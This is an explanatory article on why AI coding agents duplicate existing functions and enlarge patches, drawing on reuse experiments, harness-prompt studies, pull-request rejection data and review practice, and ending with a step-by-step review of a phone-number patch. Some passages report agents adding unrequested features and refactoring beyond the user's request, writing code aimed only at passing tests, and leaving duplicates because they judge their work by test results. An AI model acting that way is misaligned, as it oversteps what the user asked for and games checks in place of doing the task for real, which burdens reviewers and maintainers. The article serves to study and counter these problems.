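A model can write ten lines in seconds, but to call an existing function safely, it has to check what the function accepts, returns and changes, and whether other code relies on it. A separate copy also won't break when somebody changes the original, which may make copying look safer during the task. But those changes don't reach the copy either, which is why the shop's signup and billing code later disagree. This explanation is plausible, but the reuse experiments recorded only what agents read and called, not their reasons for doing so.

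Agents imitate existing code closely, so a general distrust of it can't be why they write new code. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a small web application with three files for handling tasks and three for projects, then asked agents to add a function that returns a single task. The agents could write it in either of two ways that passed the same hidden tests, such as returning the task's ID as a number or as text. The researchers tested six such choices with four agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in Codex), running each agent 15 times per condition.

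The agents made the same choice in 359 of 360 runs when they had no existing examples. When all six files contained the opposite choice, the agents followed the files, again in 359 of 360 runs.

The location of the examples strongly affected which pattern agents adopted. The table shows how often agents adopted a pattern when only the task files or only the project files used it, and the other files used the alternative.

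| Files with the pattern | In the task files | In the project files |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 21% | 0% |
| Two of three | 49% | 0% |
| All three | 96% | 4% |

Even among the task files, some examples had more effect than others. Sonnet 4.6 adopted one naming choice in 11 of 15 runs when the file that lists tasks contained one example of it, but in no runs when the other task files contained two. This is probably because listing tasks is the job most similar to returning one, though the researchers didn't test that explanation.

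In 45 runs, Sonnet chose one ID format while at least one project file used the alternative. Those project files were in its context every time, so it hadn't simply overlooked them. In 22 of the runs, it explicitly discussed the conflict and still followed the task files.

A careful developer might do the same, since the new function belongs with the task files. The researchers had also told the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, and they tested style choices, not duplicate functions. But the results suggest how an agent can follow a codebase's conventions and still duplicate its functions. An agent that imitates nearby code writes more code like it instead of calling existing code, which may be in another folder. If the files around signup each clean their own input, an agent that follows their example will write another cleaning function.

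### A rule works better than an example

A vague prompt also doesn't indicate that the existing code is trusted, so the agent has to decide whether `normalize_phone` is the shop's standard function or an old one that somebody forgot to delete.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues tested two ways of telling an agent which code to follow. They made all six files conflict with the desired choice and gave the agent a written rule, a code example or both. In the rule, they named the desired choice and stated that it took precedence over the existing code. The table shows in how many of 15 runs the agent passed the tests and made the desired choice.

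| Agent and choice | No guidance | Example | Rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, ID format | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Sol, ID format | 0 | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6, response format | 0 | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Sol, response format | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

A rule worked equally well in the project's instruction file (CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, AGENTS.md for Codex), which the harness loads automatically. In four open-source projects, a rule in that file raised the number of successful runs from 0 of 120 to 117.

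A user could apply this to code reuse by writing "use `normalize_phone` for all phone numbers" in the instruction file instead of pasting an example. This is a modest extrapolation, since the rule is as specific as those in the experiment. A general rule to reuse existing code leaves the agent to work out which function to reuse.

### Training puts no price on extra code

Suppose a model in training is unsure whether the hidden tests include a phone number with brackets. Let p be the chance that they do, and c the amount that the reward deducts for the extra code. If passing earns a reward of 1 and the extra code breaks nothing, then

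expected gain from handling brackets = p − c

If the reward has no penalty for extra code, adding code is worthwhile even when it has only a 1% chance of being needed to pass the tests. A duplicate function doesn't lower the reward either, because it passes the same tests as the original. A vague prompt makes more additions worthwhile because it leaves more unspecified behaviours that the tests might check.

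The training experiments by Zhu, Lim and Kan and by Ke and colleagues support this explanation for over-editing, but they used small models repairing isolated functions, with no existing code to reuse. To test whether it also explains duplicate functions, researchers would need to train the same agent in repositories with and without a penalty for re-implementing existing code. Comparing commercial models can't settle the question, because outsiders don't know exactly what each company rewarded.

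### The model assumes that the user wants a complete solution

A user who asks for a small fix may want only that fix, but the model may interpret the request as asking for code that handles every possible situation. This would explain why agents so often add validation and tests, and why patches are smaller when a user states limits.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes the same pattern. When someone asks for an open-ended feature, the model might also fix nearby code, extend behaviour that the request didn't mention, or commit too many tests. Anthropic suggests telling the model to report such extras instead of building them, and to build only for the most natural reading of an ambiguous request. Anthropic says this instruction substantially reduced additions and test code with no measurable change in task success, but the guide gives no figures.

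These results show that models obey limits, but not that they assume anything about what the user wants. A model with a trained habit of adding checks would also stop when told to. *Precedent or Intent?* even provides slight evidence against such an assumption. Without any examples, agents returned plain data without a wrapper and handled each error where it arose. This evidence is weak because the researchers recorded only which of two short options the agent chose, not how much extra code it wrote.

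### What the harness tells the model

Sometimes the harness's prompt includes an instruction to be thorough. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) intercepted the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five agents sent to its model. They use the term "instruction stack" for the material that the agent adds to the user's words, including instructions, facts about the environment and descriptions of tools.

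In the latest releases, the user's prompt made up less than 0.1% of the request. This exaggerates the imbalance, because the test prompt was only 21 characters long. A prompt of 1,427 characters, the average that Kim and colleagues found in real sessions, would make up between 1% and 5%. But the shop's vague prompt, at 53 characters, is less than 0.1% of what Claude Code sends. When the user's prompt sets no limits, the model has little besides the harness's text and the code from which to judge how much to do.

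The table shows how much of the instructions and background facts, excluding tool descriptions, concerned two subjects. The first, engineering guidance, covers how to analyse, change and check code. The second, role and scope, covers which tasks to do and how independently to do them.

| Agent | Engineering guidance, median release | Engineering guidance, latest | Role and scope, median release | Role and scope, latest |
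|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 12.0% | 1.1% | 11.6% | 17.0% |
| Codex | 17.3% | 13.3% | 8.8% | 8.6% |
| Gemini CLI | 30.2% | 19.7% | 6.1% | 10.3% |
| OpenCode | 15.1% | 21.8% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Qwen Code | 21.5% | 9.0% | 4.5% | 5.2% |

These shares don't measure how strongly the text affects the model, which Paixão and colleagues didn't test. They found that developers often revise the text to correct a model's behaviour. For example, one change to Gemini CLI was meant to stop it from editing code when the user had only asked a question.

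The sharp drop for Claude Code is consistent with Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). The company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, its main block of instructions, for newer models and reports no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. It moved guidance on checking and reviewing code into separate files that the agent loads when needed, so the captured first requests would not include those files.

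Many earlier releases of Claude Code prohibited comments unless the user asked for them. Newer releases include an instruction to match the surrounding code's comments, naming and idiom, so some differences between patches from different months may be due to changes in the harness. The new instruction also reinforces the agent's tendency to imitate nearby code, without directing it to call existing functions.

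OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* recommends a prompt that instructs coding agents to search for existing code before adding a helper, to reuse or extract a shared function instead of duplicating one, and to avoid speculative changes. But the same prompt also instructs them to address the root cause, not "a narrow slice", and to keep behaviour consistent across the application. For the phone number bug, these instructions could justify both calling `normalize_phone` and changing every other form that accepts a phone number.

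Anthropic's sample instruction against over-engineering prohibits unrequested features, needless error handling and helpers for one-time operations, but it doesn't mention searching for an existing helper. An agent could follow it by removing the spaces directly inside `signup`, which would make the patch shorter but still re-implement existing code. Another sample in the same guide, meant to stop models from writing code that only satisfies the tests, calls for a robust and extendable solution. A developer who copies both into one prompt gives the model conflicting reasons to keep the patch small and to enlarge it.

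### Each revision adds code

An agent that edits, runs the tests and edits again may leave parts of each failed attempt in the patch. The results of Luo and colleagues and of Mathai and colleagues are consistent with this explanation.

But revision can't be the main cause, because models change more code than necessary even in a single reply. Goel and colleagues also traced most of the unneeded code on SWE-bench Verified to the steps where agents wrote the fix.

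Agents' tendency not to remove code may matter more over the life of a project. Deleting a duplicate function means redirecting everything that calls it, which can break a test. Leaving it in place breaks nothing immediately, so an agent that judges its work by test results has little reason to clean up. This explanation is conjecture, but it is consistent with Claude Opus 4.5's failure to merge its two number parsers in SlopCodeBench.

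A vague prompt makes this worse by giving the agent no clear point at which to stop.

Extra instructions to check the work can also waste tokens. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* advises developers to remove them because that model checks its work anyway. Anthropic doesn't say whether these instructions also lead to more code. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic suggests an instruction that lets the model run any temporary checks but not turn them into extra permanent test files.

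### Why agents guess instead of asking

An agent that doesn't know what the user wants could ask, but its instructions often discourage questions. In its prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI tells the model to make reasonable assumptions and not to end with a request for clarification unless it is truly blocked. OpenAI's older cheat sheet for GPT-5 includes a sample instruction not to ask because the model can always adjust later. Anthropic offers a prompt for unattended work that tells Fable 5.1 the user can't answer, but warns that this prompt may make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests.

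Proceeding without asking questions makes sense for an overnight job or a benchmark, where nobody is there to answer. OpenAI recommends more autonomy for evaluations but acknowledges that users may want agents to ask for clarification more often in practice. Training on tasks without a user could also teach a model not to ask questions, since asking them would not be rewarded, but this is conjecture.

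Whether a question is worthwhile depends on the chance p that the guess is wrong, the cost W of a wrong guess and the cost Q of asking. If the answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

p × W > Q

Here are three invented cases from the online shop. The cost of asking includes the time the work has to wait.

| Decision | Chance of a wrong guess | Cost of a wrong guess | Expected cost of guessing | Cost of asking |
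|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the number with or without spaces | 20% | 120 minutes | 24 minutes | 2 minutes |
| What to name the new test | 30% | 1 minute | 0.3 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Save with or without spaces, user away overnight | 20% | 120 minutes | 24 minutes | 480 minutes |

The agent should ask in the first case and guess in the other two. In the overnight case, it should also state its assumption in the final message, so the user can correct a wrong guess before merging the patch.

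Telling a model that it can adjust later works only if somebody notices the mistake. A badly named test is easy to spot, but a duplicate function may go unnoticed until long after the agent has finished its task.

The companies' advice for newer models is closer to this rule. For Opus 5, Anthropic suggests telling the model to check with the user only when different readings of the request would lead to materially different work. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. Neither company reports how often its models ask when they should.

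Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) points out that the more work the model does, the more gaps in the prompt it has to fill by guessing. One solution is Codex's Plan mode, which OpenAI recommends for ambiguous tasks. In this mode, the agent gathers context and asks questions before it changes anything.

An agent usually doesn't need to ask the user whether a suitable function exists, because it can search the repository in seconds. A question becomes useful once the agent has found the function and seen what it does. For example, it might ask, "`normalize_phone` also removes hyphens. Should signup accept those too?"

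## Review practices that catch duplicates and excess changes

If an agent guesses wrong and the tests pass, only a reviewer can still stop the change. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 AI-written pull requests for issues from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They would have merged only about half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests.

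That figure is already adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. When they reviewed 47 developer patches that the projects had merged, they accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a rate of 34% would score 50%.

The maintainers rejected patches for failing to fix the issue, breaking other code or being of poor quality. The poor quality category covers both verbose code and breaches of a project's standards, so it's unclear how many patches were rejected for excess code. METR had also removed leftover debugging files and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the patches look better than they would in practice. However, the agents had no chance to revise their work after the review, and the newest models in the study date from 2025.

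### Why projects reject agents' pull requests

Rejected pull requests in real projects provide little evidence about excess code, because maintainers often give no reason for the rejection. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests and found no stated reason in 67.9% of them. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, attributed only 35.7% of 353 rejections to a clear failure by the agent. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) also counts cases in which the agent had reached a usage limit.

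In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) categorized 600 rejected pull requests written by agents. No person had engaged with 38% of them. Another 142 duplicated work already covered by another pull request, which is different from code that repeats an existing function. Only 24 contained unwanted features. In that category, one maintainer complained that "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs".

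Nakashima and colleagues found that maintainers or authors had closed eight of 545 agent pull requests for being too large, and none of 109 human ones. The difference could easily be chance. If human pull requests were closed for size at the same rate, a sample of 109 would still include none about one time in five.

There is better evidence that large pull requests fare worse. Ehsani and colleagues measured 33,596 agent pull requests and found that the unmerged ones tended to be larger, though in a random pair of one merged and one unmerged pull request, the unmerged one changed more lines only about 58% of the time. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code with 567 that the same developers made without it. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests, which added a median of 48 lines, and 91.0% of the others,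 which added a median of 24.

In a sample of merged pull requests, 39.9% of those made with Claude Code had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of the others. The most common combinations were tests with a feature, a fix or a refactoring. Many projects want those together, so having more than one purpose is not always a reason to split a pull request. In one rejection that Watanabe and colleagues describe, reviewers turned down a new design because the project's existing themes could do the same thing more simply.

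### One reviewer, often without a comment

Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, examined 25,264 agent pull requests from mid-2025. In 78.9% of them, one person both reviewed the change and committed code to it. The share rises to 88.7% when it includes cases in which one person reviewed the agent's work without changing it. If that person also wrote the prompt, nobody else checked whether the request made sense.

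The 78.9% figure probably overstates how often people correct the agent's code. Raida and Hou counted a commit as human unless its records named an agent or a bot, so a commit that an agent made under its user's name would count as human. Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged pull requests from the same dataset and found commits by reviewers in only 7.7%. In 79.1% of them, they saw no sign that a review had changed anything.

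A second reviewer doesn't seem to affect whether projects accept a pull request. In Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, Raida says that projects merged 81.2% of pull requests with one reviewer and 80.3% of those with several people involved. The study didn't follow the code after the merge, so it can't show whether the second person caught anything.

Pull requests also get less review when output rises. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests and reached that goal in ten months.

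| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Median size | 35 lines | 61 lines |

The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones didn't rise. This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it can't rule out duplicates, because a function like `clean_phone_number` works on the day of the merge. When billing fails to find a customer half a year later, a developer will probably write a new fix instead of reverting the old pull request. He et al. also warn that reverts don't measure how easy the code is to maintain.

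AI-written code doesn't have to get less human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI projects, pull requests with traces of AI use were typically 8.1 percentage points less likely to get a formal review from someone other than the author. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it.

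### Five steps for the phone number patch

A reviewer could check the agent's 36-line patch in five steps. None of these studies tests the whole procedure, and some steps have better support than others.

| Step | Catches | Misses | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the request | Unrequested features and refactoring | Duplicates that do what the request asks | Practitioners' advice; experiments show that stated limits restrain agents |
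| Separate code, tests and documentation | Tests of unrequested code | Faults within the code | Measurements of what agents add, but no test of the step |
| Search for an equivalent of each new function | Re-implementation | Logic repeated without a new function | Practitioners' advice and single cases |
| Ask for a reason for each block outside the request | Over-editing and speculative checks | Duplicates that the new code calls | An experiment in which models audited patches |
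| Send back or split the rest | Mixed changes | Duplicates in small patches | Correlations and practitioners' accounts |

### Restate the request

A reviewer might restate the shop's request as "Signup should accept phone numbers with spaces and otherwise work as before." The second half is an assumption worth confirming with whoever made the request.

The length limits and the `SignupForm` class clearly fall outside this sentence. But `clean_phone_number` passes, since removing spaces is exactly what the request needs.

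This comparison is easier if the agent lists the files and functions it plans to change before it starts, so the reviewer can check the diff against the list. GitHub advises reviewers who receive a large agent pull request without a plan to ask for a breakdown before writing any other comment. But the plan itself can be too broad. If it includes an unnecessary new `SignupForm` class, a diff that matches the plan will include that class too.

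### Separate the code from the tests

The patch has 24 changed lines of code, 12 of tests and no separate documentation. Counting code and tests separately keeps a long test file from making a small fix look large, and also leads the reviewer to notice that none of the tests calls `signup`.

GitHub recommends requiring a test that fails on the old code. The agent's tests would meet this requirement for the wrong reason. They import `PhoneValidator` and `clean_phone_number`, which don't exist in the old code, so all four would fail before they checked anything. A useful test calls a function that exists both before and after the change:

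```python
from signup import signup

def test_signup_accepts_spaces(monkeypatch):
    saved = []
    monkeypatch.setattr("signup.save_user",
                        lambda name, phone: saved.append(phone))
    signup({"name": "Ada", "phone": "020 7946 0958"})
    assert saved == ["02079460958"]
```

The `monkeypatch` line replaces `save_user` with a stand-in that records the number. This test fails on the old code because signup rejects the spaces. It passes with both the three-line fix and the agent's patch, so it confirms that the bug is fixed but doesn't detect the extra code.

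### Search for existing equivalents

GitHub says the most worthwhile thing a reviewer can do is quickly search for an existing equivalent of every new helper. If one exists, GitHub advises requiring the author to use it before the merge, because agents will later find the duplicate and copy it again.

Searching for `clean_phone_number` would find only the new function. Searching for "phone" or for an operation such as `replace(" "` would find `normalize_phone`. A reviewer should try both, since the existing function could have a name like `tidy_input`. The reviewer also has to check logic outside new functions, such as a `replace` call directly inside `signup`.

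Experience with the project helps reviewers. Farrag cites earlier research that found the share of useful review comments rose over a reviewer's first year and fell as changes touched more files. New reviewers therefore have the most to gain from searching for duplicates, though none of these sources measures how many duplicates such a search finds.

### What clone detectors can add

A clone detector could search automatically, but many detectors compare text. Here are the bodies of the two phone functions with each variable name replaced by X:

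```python
return X.replace(" ", "").replace("-", "")
return "".join(X for X in X if X not in " -")
```

The two versions share little except `return` and some punctuation. A detector with a threshold low enough to match them would also match many unrelated one-line functions. Huang and colleagues point out that comparing file hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file's contents, misses a function duplicated in a new file. Keyword search fails when the two versions use different words.

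Embedding search, the method behind the crewAI comparison, can list existing functions that seem to do the same job as a new one. According to *Selecting and Combining Large Language Models for Scalable Code Clone Detection* (2025), fast approximate search makes this practical for large collections of code.

Choosing a similarity cut-off for identifying duplicate functions is difficult. *Identifying and Characterizing Semantic Clones of Solidity Functions* (2026) used a language model to summarise functions written in Solidity, a language for blockchain programs. It then compared the summaries using three embedding models and counted any pair with a similarity above 0.8 as clones.

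| Embedding model | Clones found | Non-clones correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 31% | 84% |
| BERT-base | 85% | 28% |
| CodeBERT-base | 93% | 0% |

CodeBERT found the most clones only because it labeled nearly everything a clone. A score of 0.8 evidently means something different in each model, so a short list of similar functions, such as the five closest, would help a reviewer more than an automatic decision about whether a function is a duplicate.

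A language model can then compare the candidates. The prompt in *Type-IV Code Clone Detection via Layer-Wise Non-Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026), for example, gives a model two functions and asks only whether they are semantic clones. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* (2025) calls consistent answers crucial for practical use, so the reviewer shouldn't rely on a single yes-or-no answer. It is more direct to call `normalize_phone` instead of `clean_phone_number` and run the tests.

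### Ask for reasons, but not for more code

For each block outside the restated request, the reviewer can ask the agent why it is there. A good reason is that the request or a project rule calls for the block, or that something breaks without it. Nobody asked for the length limits, and they exclude real customers, even though the agent could plausibly argue that very short numbers are often typing errors. Nobody plans to extend `SignupForm`, so being easier to extend is not a good reason to add it.

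Asking an agent to justify or remove each block of a finished patch has some experimental support. Models that had to do this removed about a third of the unneeded code and rarely broke anything. But it doesn't expose duplicates, because the agent can truthfully justify `clean_phone_number` by saying that signup calls it, even if an existing function does the same thing.

A reviewer's question can also make a patch worse. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) tested a system in which one agent writes code, a second reviews it and a third criticises the review. One task, `astropy-14182`, was to add a `header_rows` option for writing tables in a particular text format. An agent working alone solved it with a 24-line patch that passed the hidden tests.

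In the run with reviewers, the reviewing agent asked during planning, "what if the user calls read() separately?" The critic didn't object that this was outside the issue. The coding agent then added a `read()` method and removed an existing setting, producing a 32-line patch that failed the tests.

The question was reasonable, since someone who writes a table may want to read it back, and the failure shows only that the extra code was wrong. But the coding agent treated the question as an instruction to write code. A reviewer can avoid this by saying what the agent should do with the answer, for instance: "If `read()` is outside this issue, leave it alone and mention it in your reply."

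In another case, the same system produced a smaller patch than two other methods. Those methods tried to restore chart settings in matplotlib after the program had erased them, and their patches of 45 and 50 lines failed the tests. In response to the critic's objection, the coding agent instead stopped the program from erasing the settings, with a patch of about 20 lines that passed.

Across all 500 tasks, the system solved 75.2%, compared with 71.6% for the agent alone, but used about 4.5 times as many tokens. Review therefore helped overall, but Qiu and Gill describe only these two cases in detail, so it's unclear how often AI review enlarges a patch.

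### Send back or split what remains

For the phone number patch, the reviewer could write:

> Please call `normalize_phone` from `billing` and delete `clean_phone_number`. Restore the rest of `signup`, and remove `PhoneValidator`, `SignupForm` and their tests. Add one test that calls `signup` with spaces in the number. If you think we need length limits, suggest them separately.

The agent should run the tests again after these removals, since shortening a finished patch can break it, as the experiments with RECAP showed.

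GitHub suggests asking for a smaller pull request when the original touches more than five unrelated files, the reviewer can't describe its purpose in one sentence, it has no plan or description, or the checks fail and only test files have changed. The agent's patch touches two files, so the file limit wouldn't catch it. The one-sentence rule might, because the patch repairs signup, restructures it and restricts who can use it.

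A line limit would also miss this patch, and a strict one could discourage useful tests. Size limits are best used as a signal that a change needs splitting, because a patch's size doesn't show whether it contains duplicate or unnecessary code.

In *Anti-patterns*, the programmer Simon Willison says the person who ran the agent should review the code and the agent's description of it before asking anyone else to. They should also include evidence such as notes on manual testing or screenshots. Willison prefers several small pull requests to one large one, and points out that an agent can easily split up a large one. The advice is sensible, but he doesn't provide measurements to support it.

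### Restarting a 13,758-line pull request

In *The “One More Prompt” risk of agentic coding*, Antoine van der Lee describes working without such limits while using agents to build a screenshot and video editor for RocketSim, a tool for app developers. The feature had a plan, but each small problem seemed to need just one more prompt, and the pull request grew to 13,758 added lines and 1,057 removed. Van der Lee had not reviewed all of it carefully, and the last prompts broke more than they fixed.

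Van der Lee started again from the main version of the program and kept the huge branch as a reference. Van der Lee prompted each new agent to compare the two, "Find the smallest next change we can copy over" and simplify the code instead of copying it blindly. The agent planned first, and Van der Lee chose among its suggestions, reviewed every file and merged each piece only when it looked solid. Some pull requests did little more than make existing code accessible to other parts of the program.

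A few pull requests still had more than 20 files and several hundred lines, which van der Lee considers massive, but each had a single purpose. Bugs that predate the feature or can wait are now candidates for separate pull requests.

The account omits the amount of code in the second version and the number of faults the reviews found. The second attempt also had the advantage of a working example, which most first attempts lack. Still, the account shows that a developer can salvage an oversized change without reviewing it all at once or throwing it away.

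### Turn a review comment into a rule

A reviewer who finds a duplicate can help prevent another by adding a rule to the project's instruction file that names the original function. Specific rules about code style worked well in such files, but a rule like this helps only with the functions it names.

Adding every helper to the instruction file could backfire. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* warns that a bad instruction file is worse than none. AutoGPT, an open-source agent project, had put such files everywhere, and they drew agents' attention to irrelevant files. Farrag cites one study in which instruction files raised costs but barely changed benchmark results, and another in which adding a file raised the merge rate in some projects and lowered it in others. A short list of functions that agents have duplicated is probably safer than a complete one.

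GitHub also suggests giving automated reviewers their own instructions, for example to flag new utilities so that someone can check them for duplication. This catches duplicates even when the coding agent ignored the rule.

### Should agents replace human reviewers?

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents should review most changes without a human. Agents can find defects, enforce style and explain a change faster and more cheaply than people can. Human reviewers faced with hundreds of lines tend to approve them because the code looks right and the tests pass. Agents also write code faster than people can read it, so mandatory human review becomes a bottleneck. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code.

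At the company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer's workload doubled, and most of the added reviews were approvals without a comment. A reviewer who approves a patch without commenting probably hasn't searched the codebase for an existing `normalize_phone`.

It is less clear that review agents save money. AutoGPT's review system starts eight agents for each pull request it reviews and runs the whole program. According to GitHub, this is so expensive that the project now uses the system only for very small or very large pull requests.

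Monperrus's argument is weakest on duplicates. One objection to it is that only people know a system well enough to notice when a new abstraction duplicates an old one. Monperrus replies that ordinary review doesn't reliably catch this either, and that design documents and separate architecture reviews are better places to do so. Those might prevent a second billing system, but hardly any design document would mention a function for cleaning phone numbers. The automatic checks that Monperrus proposes, such as test coverage, security scans and style reports, wouldn't catch the duplicate either. The agent wrote tests for `clean_phone_number`, so its test coverage is high.

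Human reviewers sometimes catch such faults. Farrag cites a study of OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform, in which reviewers pointed out problems such as duplicated functionality and developers fixed most of them.

An agent could still be better than a person at searching for duplicates, because it can check every new function in every pull request without getting tired. The agents in RepoReuse often read a suitable function and wrote their own anyway, but recognising a duplicate when asked may be easier than remembering to reuse code during another task. None of these studies compares agents with people at finding duplicates.

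A reviewing agent should have to show its evidence. In Qiu and Gill's experiments with 100 real pull requests, a critic raised a genuine problem but dropped it when the reviewing agent replied confidently without citing any code. The researchers then changed the instructions so that the reviewing agent had to cite code that confirmed or refuted the bug, though the critic could still raise a concern without citing code. Agreement with human reviewers' comments, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.457 to 0.533. For duplicates, the reviewing agent would have to name the existing function and its file, or list the searches that found nothing.

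*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) examined 44 documents that take a position on the future of pull requests, and only one would abolish both pull requests and human review. GitHub recommends automated review before a person looks at the change. In the shop's case, an agent could report that `normalize_phone` already exists and that the new limits reject six-digit numbers. Someone who knows the shop's customers would then decide whether to keep the limits.
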